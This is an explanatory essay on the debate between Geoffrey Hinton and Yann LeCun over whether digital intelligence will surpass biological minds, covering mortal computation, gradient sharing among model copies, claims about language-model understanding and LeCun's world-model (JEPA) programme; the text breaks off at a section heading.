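# Hinton and LeCun on whether digital intelligence will surpass biological minds

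## How Hinton changed his mind about digital minds, 2022 to 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are two of the computer scientists most responsible for modern artificial intelligence. Both expect machines to match or pass human intelligence eventually, but since 2023 they have disagreed in public about how and when that will happen and how dangerous it would be. Hinton thinks digital minds have an advantage no brain can match, because identical copies of one network can pool what each has learned, while a brain's knowledge dies with it. LeCun answers that current AI understands the physical world less well than a cat does and poses no existential threat.

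Hinton came to his position late, while doing research based on nearly the opposite view. For decades he had assumed that artificial networks would get better as they became more like brains.

### The two men

Hinton began graduate work in AI at Edinburgh in 1972, when nearly everyone in the field wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He wanted to build machines that learned, using networks loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled promising his supervisor that he would switch to symbols if he couldn't make networks work in six months, and then needing another six. By his account, it ended up taking fifty years.

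LeCun read a 1983 paper by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski at the start of his graduate studies and decided he had to talk to them. He told the story to Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton in the *New Yorker* in 2023. Scanlan annotated the profile for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard. LeCun became Hinton's student and collaborator. He and his colleagues later built a large database of handwritten numerals and used it to train networks that could read postal codes.

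For a long time such networks were only moderately good at anything, mostly because computers were slow and labelled data was scarce. Hinton told Rothman that if he had started a program on a fast research computer in 1985 and left it running until 2023, the fastest AI systems of 2023 would have caught up with it in under a second. The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, an eight-layer network that Hinton built with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever to recognise objects in photographs. Google bought their three-person company the next year for $44 million, and Hinton worked there half-time until 2023. LeCun went to Meta, which he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio, for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation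 quoted by the University of Toronto.

### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. These connection strengths, called weights, hold what the network has learned. The weights are set by training, not written by hand. Training usually starts with random weights, feeds in an example and measures how far the output is from the right answer.

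The hard part is working out how much each weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised in a 1986 paper in *Nature*, calculates this for all the weights in one sweep. Testing them one at a time in a large network would take billions of trials or more for one small improvement. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. The result is a gradient, which lists how steeply the error on that data rises as each weight increases. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, so *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small number such as 0.001. The procedure repeats over a vast number of examples.

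To calculate accurately how much each unit contributed to an error, backpropagation needs an accurate record of what every unit did as the network produced its output. A digital computer has this record but, as far as anyone knows, a brain does not. The 1986 paper said that the method was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

Hinton never much liked backpropagation, which he found intellectually unsatisfying. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, which learns by alternating between real data and data it generates itself. This was the design in the 1983 paper that had attracted LeCun, but LeCun told Rothman that he found it ugly because it relied on randomness, and that he found backpropagation "super clean". Hinton conceded that backpropagation "just works better". So he had already given up a more brain-like method for a less brain-like one long before 2023.

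A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer, reason or act. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one. Hinton argues that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the text, so training for prediction forces the network towards understanding. He therefore rejects the description of such a system as mere autocomplete.

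### Two kinds of hardware

As a student at Cambridge, Hinton used to visit the philosopher Bernard Williams, who pointed out that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements in the brain. In a computer, the software is independent of the machine. Fifty years later, this difference became central to Hinton's case.

Digital computers use extra energy to keep software separate from hardware. Their transistors run at voltages high enough that a one is never mistaken for a zero, and manufacturers make the chips so precisely that every chip of a given type does exactly the same thing. Weights trained on one machine will therefore run on another. Analog hardware can use very little power because it computes directly with physical quantities such as currents and conductances. These quantities vary from one device to the next, so weights trained on one device are not guaranteed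 to work on another.

Hinton contrasts the power used to train a large model, on the order of a megawatt, with the thirty watts used by something like a brain, a ratio of more than 30,000 to one. Part of the gap comes from moving data. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) reports that moving numbers between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on them. A brain avoids this because its connections both store the weights and do the multiplying. The paper also cites an estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours. That energy would run a thirty-watt brain for about 4,900 years. This comparison slightly overstates the machine's disadvantage, since any number of computers can use the weights from one training run.

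### Knowledge that dies with the device

Hinton named the low-power alternative "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). If a device learns by using its own quirks, including unmeasured ones, its weights are useful only on that device, "so the computation they perform is mortal: it dies with the hardware". Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes this passage and turns it into a formal definition. Every digital processor has an instruction set, a list of basic operations that all chips of its type must carry out in the same way, and programs are arrangements of those operations. A computation is immortal if it can be built entirely from such operations, and mortal otherwise. Kleiner acknowledges that this defines mortal computation only by what it is not, and that nobody yet has a constructive definition.

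A made-up example with a single connection shows why weights learned on one analog chip don't work properly on another. On the first chip, the connection passes 20% more current than its setting calls for, so learning compensates by setting it to about 0.83, where an ideal chip would need 1. If that setting is copied to a second chip, whose corresponding connection passes 20% less current than it should, the result is about 0.67, a third too little. A real network has billions of connections, each with its own deviation, and errors in one layer carry into the next. The problem is worse in brains, because a neuron in one person's brain has no particular counterpart in another's to copy the setting to.

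One network can still copy another's behaviour. The technique is called distillation, and Hinton had worked on it earlier as a way to transfer the knowledge of a large network to one small enough to fit on a phone. A pupil network trains to reproduce a teacher network's outputs, including the probabilities assigned to answers the teacher rejects. Hinton explained this to Rothman with the example of an art teacher. A pupil learns much more from hearing that a painting is a peculiar Titian with a good deal of Raphael in it than from hearing only that it is a Titian. Distillation doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, so it works between devices whose internals have nothing in common.

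Sharing knowledge this way is also slow. It is even slower between people, because they communicate in sentences rather than long lists of probabilities. Hinton's usual example is trying to explain what he knows about quantum mechanics, which is a long and painful process.

### The reversal

In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to make mortal computers work. He envisaged chips that would learn by varying their conductances. Nobody could copy one chip's learning to another, so each would have "to go to school", but the chips would be cheap to run. He thought this a worthwhile trade-off, and he spoke enthusiastically about it to Rothman even after he had stopped believing that mortal computing was the stronger route.

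The analog chips needed a learning procedure other than backpropagation, which requires an accurate model of the hardware. Nobody has such a model for a device full of unknown quirks. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm instead. It runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights so that its units respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data. Because it has no backward pass, it does not need a model of the hardware. Procedures of this sort worked on small networks, but backpropagation outperformed them by a growing margin as Hinton made the networks bigger. He began to suspect that the problem was the analog approach rather than his algorithms. He dates this change of mind to the beginning of 2023.

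This reason is weaker than it may look because it compares backpropagation with the best analog procedures people have found. Brains learn by some procedure that nobody has identified, and it may be better than anything Hinton tried.

Hinton also said at the EmTech Digital conference in early May 2023 that language models have far fewer connections than a brain and yet know about a thousand times as much as a person (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Elsewhere he put the figures at roughly one trillion connections for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 100 trillion for a brain. He inferred that backpropagation may pack knowledge into connections better than the brain's own method does. But the models were also trained on vastly more text than anyone could read, and his comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that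 of the training data.

Hinton's main reason was that digital models can be copied. Many machines can run the same weights, learn from different data and merge the results, so every copy gets what any one of them learns. This reason does not depend on backpropagation being a better way to learn than the brain's.

Using the systems also influenced Hinton. He had replied to an interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It missed the pun on the drug OxyContin until he pointed out the space before "moron". He was astonished that it then understood. Still, he told the BBC, as Fortune (2023) reported, that as far as he could tell the chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people. He said GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than a person but reasoned less well, and he expected its reasoning to improve quickly.

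Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he would leave, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He left at the end of April, and *The New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. His explanations differ in emphasis. That week, according to CNN, he said that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and did not want to criticise Google. A year later he told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that he left "because I was old" and used the occasion to warn people, mainly that AI systems might one day take control.

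On 25 May he set out the whole argument at Cambridge in a public lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract, on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), covers the choice of hardware, how analog knowledge dies with its hardware, how slow education is, and the two digital advantages, sharing and backpropagation. Hinton concludes that large digital systems probably acquire knowledge far better than brains do, and that they "may soon be much more intelligent than us". The first claim follows fairly directly from the argument. The second also assumes that acquiring knowledge faster and on a larger scale amounts to greater intelligence or leads to it, which LeCun disputes.

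### Scanning as well as teaching

Hinton's contrast depends on analog knowledge being impossible to copy directly to other hardware. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023), questioned this in *Hinton*, posted in February 2023, three months before the Cambridge lecture. Hinton had said in a talk that his view ruled out uploading a brain to a computer. The writer agreed that a structural copy of an analog device won't behave exactly like the original, but thought one could get much closer than distillation alone allows. One would physically scan the device, as engineers examine a processor, and use a trained AI system to convert the scan into settings for the new hardware. The new device would start as a rough replica, and distillation from the original would then correct it.

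Whether the LessWrong proposal could work depends partly on what makes a computation mortal, and Kleiner finds two readings in Hinton's paper. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details no outsider happens to know, so a good enough scanner would make it immortal. On the second, it exploits physical properties that no digital description fully captures, so every scan will miss something. Kleiner's formal definition fits only the second reading, because Kleiner treats every computation that a standard digital computer could carry out as a program, and every program as immortal. But the proposal needs only a scan good enough to give the pupil a head start.

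If the proposal worked, "dies with the hardware" would be too strong, and mortality would become a matter of how much is lost and how hard it would be to save the rest. Hinton's point about sharing would mostly still hold. Two analog devices with the same knowledge would store it in different settings, so nobody could average their weights, and each exchange would need another round of scanning, conversion and retraining, which digital copies don't need. The proposal also does little for people today, because nobody can scan a living brain in nearly enough detail.

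The same writer also questioned whether machines must give up being copyable to save so much energy. Most of the saving might come from computing inside the memory, which a copyable chip can do too. If so, engineers could build machines that use little energy and are easy to copy, and brains could lose even the one clear advantage Hinton grants them, that they run on thirty watts.

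## The argument of the 2024 Romanes Lecture and its later tests

Hinton gave the best-known version of his case in "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?", his Romanes Lecture of 19 February 2024. The Romanes Lecture is an annual public lecture at Oxford. He had once thought superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, might take up to a century, but according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture*, he now expected it much sooner.

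Hinton argued that language models really understand language, that identical digital copies can share what they learn far faster than people can, and that biological computation has the advantage only where energy is scarce. He concluded that digital intelligence will probably surpass ours, and put the probability of this happening within 20 years at 0.5. About half the slides listed in a blogger's outline, *AI之父辛顿最新演讲* (2024), concern the claim about understanding.

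### Whether language models understand

"I am making a very strong claim that these models do understand," Hinton told the audience, as the Financial Times reported. His argument starts with a tiny network he built in 1985, when there were two rival theories of word meaning. Psychologists treated a word's meaning as a set of features, so a cat is animate, furry and possibly a pet, and a dog shares most of those features. Researchers in symbolic AI thought a word's meaning lay in its relations to other words.

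Hinton's network combined the two. It learned about families from three-part statements such as "Colin has-father James". It turned each name and relationship into a list of features, and it learned through backpropagation how the features of the first two items should interact to predict the third. A symbolic program would have needed an explicit rule that if X's mother is Y, and Y's husband is Z, then X's father is Z. The network contained no such rule and stored no sentences, yet it could complete sentences it had never seen, according to the abstract of a later version of the talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

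Hinton thinks a large language model does the same thing with more words, more layers and more complicated interactions. He compares words to Lego blocks that have thousands of dimensions and can change shape, and understanding a sentence to adjusting the blocks until they fit together. In his Hobart lecture of January 2026 he illustrated this with the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Someone who has never seen the verb can guess that it means something violent, because the other words rule out most other meanings.

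He also cites examples of what the models can do. He told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were blue, white or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted them all white in two years. It advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. When he asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, it answered that both are chain reactions, but on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton's explanation is that a model has to fit a great deal of knowledge into few connections, so training pushes it to find structure that different subjects share.

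Models also make things up, which critics take as evidence that they don't understand. Hinton replies that people do this too, and that psychologists call it confabulation. In an interview on StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he gave the example of John Dean, who testified about meetings in Nixon's White House without knowing there were tapes. Dean got the cover-up broadly right, but attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people in meetings they hadn't attended.

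What models can do is stronger evidence than how they work. Nobody knows whether brains turn words into features as the 1985 network did, so the likeness to people is still a hypothesis. But good answers can also mislead. According to Ludditus' *The Great AI Leap Forward*, Marina Mancoridis and three colleagues coined the term "potemkin understanding" for a model that passes a test without grasping the concepts behind it. A model might explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to write a poem that follows it. A person who can explain the scheme can usually write the poem, so tests designed for people can overrate models.

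That is a good reason not to infer much from one paint puzzle. It has less force against systems that solve previously unsolved problems, as AI did in mathematics in 2026. The rest of Hinton's argument also works with a weaker premise. If machines solved nearly every kind of problem better than people, they would have surpassed us in the sense that matters for his forecast, whether or not we called what they do understanding.

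### How copies share what they learn

To share weights, engineers first load the same network onto *N* machines. Each copy processes different data and computes its own gradient. The machines then average the gradients, and every copy applies the same average. For any one weight *w*, the update is

*w* ← *w* − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

where *g*₁ is the first copy's gradient for that weight, *g*ₙ is the last copy's, and η is the small number that sets the size of the step. All the copies are still identical afterwards, so they can repeat the procedure on new data.

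Suppose the same weight is 0.50 in two copies of a network. Training on each copy's own data would raise the weight by 0.04 in the first copy and lower it by 0.01 in the second. The average change is (0.04 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.015, so the weight becomes 0.515 in both copies. It has gone up in the second copy, although that copy's data alone would have lowered it. This is a compromise, but the network has billions of other weights to adjust, and over many rounds training can usually produce settings that suit both sets of data.

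In his lecture at Queen's University in January 2026, Hinton compared this to a thousand students who each take a different course and all end up knowing the content of all thousand. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, and he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. In a 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That equals about ten billion sentences, which would take about 1,600 years to say aloud without a break at five seconds each.

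Hinton's estimate of how much more efficiently digital copies share information than people varies from talk to talk. In Bristol in June 2025, he said they were "millions of times more efficient". In Hobart on 7 January 2026, he assumed an exchange of a billion bits, which makes the ratio ten million. At Queen's three weeks later he said billions, and the trillion bits he mentioned to Kantrowitz imply ten billion. The ratio depends on the size of the network and on how many bits one counts per weight. These figures all measure the amount of data sent, not how much the copies learn.

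### How much of the advantage survives

Much of that traffic is redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues reported in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9% of the gradient exchange in the training they studied was unnecessary, and they compressed it several hundredfold without losing accuracy. But a sentence can convey more than its 100 bits suggest because the listener already has most of the background, so a driver who hears "The bridge is closed" has enough information to change route.

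The advantage would still be large even if only a thousandth of the trillion bits mattered. The remaining billion bits would equal the information in ten million sentences, or about 19 months of non-stop talking.

A more serious limit is that sharing gives a model breadth but doesn't necessarily make it think better than someone who has read less. If each copy handles the same number of examples, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient that one machine would get from all the examples together. Ten thousand copies that average their gradients at every step are therefore equivalent to one learner that reads far more in the same time. This explains how one model can know about both Slovenian tax deadlines and organic chemistry. Hinton could answer that breadth helps with thinking, since noticing that a compost heap resembles an atom bomb requires knowing about both. That seems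 right, but it is a separate claim from the one about bandwidth.

Copies can also help each other without sharing weights. Hinton told StarTalk about a Microsoft system that diagnoses better than most doctors, in which several copies of a model play different roles and discuss a patient's case. The copies communicate in words, as a human committee would, but they are cheap to make and can work very fast. The bandwidth calculation includes neither advantage.

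Averaging also requires the copies to stay nearly identical. If two networks learned to recognise birds from different random starting weights, the first unit might detect beaks and the second eyes in one network, and the reverse in the other. Averaging their weights would produce two units that each respond to a mix of beaks and eyes. So two companies can't simply average their models, and even copies of one model can't learn separately for too long before they are averaged.

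The copies can train separately for a while, though. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each copy takes about 500 training steps before the copies combine their accumulated changes. In the original experiments, this worked about as well as constant exchange. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends only part of the network at a time and cuts the necessary bandwidth by about a factor of 100. These methods support Hinton's point that digital copies can pool experience, even across distant sites. They also confirm that training doesn't need most of the bits he counts.

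Another gap in the argument is what happens after training. In 2023 Hinton said, as quoted by MIT Sloan, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This describes copies in training. The weights of most public models stay fixed after release, so a model that works something out in one conversation doesn't pass it on to the copies in millions of others. Developers can train a later version on records of use, but that is slower and more selective than the quotation suggests.

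Some researchers want models to keep learning while in use. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build such systems. A major obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new changes weights that held older knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn.

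Even if this works, it could make sharing harder. Copies that spent months learning from different users would diverge, and averaging them would stop working unless they merged often enough. Hinton's argument requires both continual learning and regular merging, and so far developers have mostly achieved only the merging, during training.

### Energy, and why brains are not digital

Hinton cited energy to explain why evolution never produced brains with such a useful ability to copy and share. Digital computation "requires a lot of energy, and so it would never evolve", he said, in a passage quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years*. Animals had to exploit the quirks of their own hardware to keep their energy needs low.

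Multiplication shows how much extra work digital computation can require. A digital chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers in the simplest way needs about 16 × 16 = 256 single-bit operations. An analog device can apply a voltage across a conductance, and the resulting current is the product. Hinton concluded that biological computation is great for evolving but that "digital computation is just better".

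The energy premise explains why brains are analog, but it isn't evidence that digital systems are better at anything. That evidence has to come from the sharing argument and from what the systems do. Energy still matters for machines, because a society that wants more digital intelligence has to build power stations and data centres, an option evolution did not have. The trade-off may not be permanent. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, which would combine the size of a large model with the power use of a brain.

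### Fewer connections, more experience

Hinton often supports his conclusion by comparing connection counts. In the Romanes Lecture he said that GPT-4 had thousands of times more knowledge than a person, stored in about 2% as many weights, and in Hobart he said that GPT-5 had about 1% as many connections as the brain. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so these percentages are estimates.

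Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*, reported that Hinton attributed this knowledge to sharing among thousands of identical agents that learn from thousands of datasets. "Thousands of times" is plausible for the kind of knowledge found in books, but nobody has counted what a person knows, which includes how to tie a shoelace and what a friend's voice sounds like. Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, took the claim as in effect a yes to the question in the lecture's title. Having more facts isn't enough to justify that answer, since an encyclopedia also contains more facts than any of its readers know.

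In 2023 Hinton inferred from such counts that backpropagation may be a better learning method than the brain's, although models also see far more text than people do.

Hinton put the point differently on StarTalk in February 2026. A person lives for two or three billion seconds, he said. The brain has 100 trillion connections, which is 50,000 for every second of a two-billion-second life. A large language model has far fewer connections and thousands of times more experience. It has to pack a huge amount of experience into few connections, and backpropagation is very good at that. The brain has to extract as much as it can from each experience, so in Hinton's words the two are "solving slightly different problems".

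This is a good reply, but its concession is large, because if the problems differ, success at one doesn't show that backpropagation is the better learning method overall. Machines should do best where data is plentiful or where they can produce it themselves. People may keep an advantage where examples are few or slow to collect, as in a new scientific field or an unfamiliar physical job.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to machines, because a newborn brain has been shaped by evolution, while a new network usually starts with random weights. A trained model can also use a new word after seeing it once in a conversation, without any change to its weights. Even so, Hinton doesn't claim that text is the best way for models to learn. "They could also learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world," he said in October 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton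 fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

The difference in data also weakens one of Hinton's arguments about language. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he said that language models refute Noam Chomsky's view that people need innate knowledge to learn grammar, since the models start with none and learn grammar extremely well. The models show that a general learning method can succeed given enough text, but not whether it could succeed with the much smaller amount of language a child hears, which is the case Chomsky's theory was meant to explain.

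### Learning from contradictions

Models that depend on so much data might stop improving when they run out of it, but Hinton answers that they can produce their own. Early Go programs imitated expert moves and could never get much better than the experts. Later programs played against themselves, which gave them an unlimited supply of games to learn from, and they became far stronger than any person.

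Hinton thinks reasoning could do the same for language. Suppose a model believes some premises, reasons from them to a conclusion and notices that it doesn't believe the conclusion. Then a premise, the reasoning or its view of the conclusion must be wrong, and the model can learn by fixing the mistake. He told StarTalk that he believed Google's Gemini was already starting to work like this. At a conference in New York in late May 2026, he said the method could make language models "hugely smarter without a lot more data" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

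The analogy is flawed because a game of Go ends with a winner, whereas a contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong. Suppose a model believes that all metals sink in water, that sodium is a metal and that sodium floats. It can restore consistency by giving up the first belief, which is false, or the third, which is true. A model with many accurate beliefs about chemistry will probably choose correctly, because denying that sodium floats would conflict with its beliefs about sodium's density. A model with less background could settle on a consistent set of false beliefs, and would then need an experiment, or at least new information, to correct them.

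Sutton is more sceptical about data that models generate themselves. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, they argue, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations against experience.

Mathematics suits Hinton's proposal much better. He describes it as a closed system, in which an AI can make conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. This is possible because a proof can be checked without experiments or observations. Success in mathematics is good evidence that models can go beyond the people they learned from, but weaker evidence about subjects in which ideas have to be tested against the world.

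### Hinton's record as a forecaster

The premises in the Romanes Lecture contain no dates, so the even odds within 20 years are Hinton's judgement rather than a conclusion of the argument. He had already shortened his timeline in 2023, from 30–50 years to 5–20. A 50% chance within 20 years is, if anything, slightly more cautious than that, although Analytics India Magazine presented it as a further shortening. He repeated the figure in a June 2024 interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024). In the lecture he also said that AI would probably be "much smarter than us" within a hundred years.

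Hinton's best-known failed prediction came in 2016, when he said radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. He has since admitted the mistake, according to a profile on CEOInterviews, and blames it partly on the elasticity of healthcare, meaning that people use more of a service when it gets cheaper or faster. He also says he didn't fully understand what radiologists do. His explanation is about medicine and work more than the abilities of neural networks. Because the Romanes forecast concerns abilities, the mistake counts less against it than against his predictions about jobs.

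He has also underestimated AI's progress. He told StarTalk that ten years earlier, even enthusiasts like him would not have predicted a system that could answer any question at the level of "a not very good expert". He compares forecasting AI to driving in fog. On a clear night, a car twice as far ahead looks a quarter as bright, but fog removes a fixed fraction of the light for every yard, so a car may be easy to see at 100 yards and invisible at 200. He argues that if AI improves exponentially, people can predict a few years ahead but will be hopeless at predicting ten. By that standard, his own 20-year odds deserve little confidence and could be either too high or too low.

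At the New York conference, Hinton predicted more specifically that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, and thought it might also match Einstein in about 20 years. He had learned that day that an AI had proved one of Paul Erdős's conjectures using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it.

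## LeCun's claim that AI is below a cat, 2022 to 2026

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus* with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said he had no doubt that one day "machines will be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science". But he thinks the systems that impress Hinton lack abilities that a house cat has, and won't gain them by being made bigger.

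The comparison became well known in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that they would first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. He explained the comparison to the *Wall Street Journal* that October, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He said a cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and that the leading AI models, including those of Meta, his employer at the time, had none of these. He said the models could seem to reason because they remembered so much, but they were only regurgitating their training data.

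In the same interview, LeCun gave a short answer to Hinton's argument that language models understand, which TechSpot quoted as "you can manipulate language and not be smart." He also uses the cat comparison to support his view that AI won't wipe out humanity. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect doesn't worry him "at all".

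LeCun was comparing AI with a cat on four abilities, not on how much it knows. A system could gain some of these abilities without the others. He thought, for three reasons, that language models would not gain them.

### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun's first argument compares the data a child takes in with the data a language model trains on. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and he assumes that each carries one byte per second, which makes 2 megabytes per second for both eyes. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

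2,000,000 bytes per second × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

In an interview reported by IT之家 (2026) on 30 November, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, LeCun said that a typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three bytes each, he said, they come to 60 to 90 trillion bytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

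On LeCun's latest figures, a child takes in less than twice as much data as the largest models, which is a problem for an argument about quantity. In early 2024, he assumed that each nerve fibre carried ten bytes per second and that the models were trained on much less text than he now assumes, which put the child about fifty times ahead.

Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. An hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling counts for as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. Text is far denser, because a writer has already chosen what to record. LeCun agrees that language is highly compressed (Litman, 2026, *The Annotated JEPA*), but he thinks this helps his case because a model that predicts words learns how people communicate, not how objects behave. He has also argued that the repetition in video is useful because a learner can only predict one part of its data from another if the parts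 are related.

That reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from the quantity of data to the kind. Children born blind receive almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes and still develop human intelligence. They are a counterexample only to the claim about quantity, because they can still touch, hear and move around. The arithmetic also leaves out the images and video that many leading models now train on.

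On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone can see that the object will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 OpenAI's models were correctly predicting that the object would move. A model could have picked up the answer from a transcript of the podcast, but models also handle versions with other objects, which a memorised answer wouldn't cover. Apparently enough people had written about trays, carts and moving furniture for a model to infer the answer.

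Newer experiments also suggest that text conveys a good deal about the visible world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared the vectors, or lists of numbers, through which words affect the output of a text-only model with those of a model that describes images. It found one rotation that roughly matched the two sets, and the rotation also worked for words that had not been used to find it. When a rotated word vector was inserted into part of an image's internal representation, the image model reported a different object in that part only. Knowing which objects are alike is much less than knowing what happens when one falls. Still, if the text-only model had learned only how people communicate, its vectors should not match those of a model that had learned from pictures this closely.

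### Errors that multiply

In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were doomed for a mathematical reason. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has some probability *e* of taking it outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never is. LeCun thought fixing this would require a major redesign.

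The formula is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold. A model can notice a mistake in its working and go back. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Over 10,000 steps it would still nearly always fail, and to get back to 90% it would have to correct 999 errors in every 1,000. Errors do compound, but the length of task a model can manage depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how well it checks its work.

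In mathematics, software such as Lean can check proofs, so an AI system can keep trying until each step is valid. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) reported that the refutation came with a Lean proof. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. LeCun's formula predicts that AI will fail at such tasks, because one bad step can ruin a long proof. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models could not have regurgitated them.

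LeCun has since distinguished "pure" language models from systems that search. He told Manyika that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He also pointed out that a computer can check programs and proofs, while most other answers need a person to judge them. This gives him a principled reason to treat mathematics as a special case. His distinction between pure models and systems that search preserves his 2023 argument, but only for systems that write an answer straight through without searching or checking, which is not how developers now tackle hard problems.

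### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

LeCun's third argument, which motivates his own research programme, is about video. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody can do the same for video frames, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

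Much of what the next frame will contain isn't in the current one, either. In his keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, published in translation in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* in September 2026, LeCun gave the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. No amount of computing can determine from the picture whether someone is about to walk in. A system that has to predict every pixel therefore spends much of its computation on details that nobody could predict.

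Scientists deal with this by leaving out details. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and leaves out the position and speed of each molecule. LeCun thinks finding such descriptions is fundamental to both science and intelligence.

He wants AI to use them in a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and picking one that should lead to the goal. This lets it deal with situations it has never encountered, whereas a system that imitates examples needs examples of something similar.

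LeCun's design for learning such models is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns what the system observes into a shorter abstract description. A second network, the predictor, uses the description of the present to predict the description of what comes next. If *x* is the present observation, *y* the next one and *a* the action, training reduces the difference between

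Predictor(Encoder(*x*), *a*) and Encoder(*y*).

When a glass is about to slide off a table, a model that generates video has to draw the position of every shard, but a JEPA can simply predict that there will be a broken glass on the floor. However, if a JEPA's encoder gives the same description of everything, every prediction is perfect and the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and training has to prevent it by keeping the descriptions varied and informative.

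### How well JEPA has done

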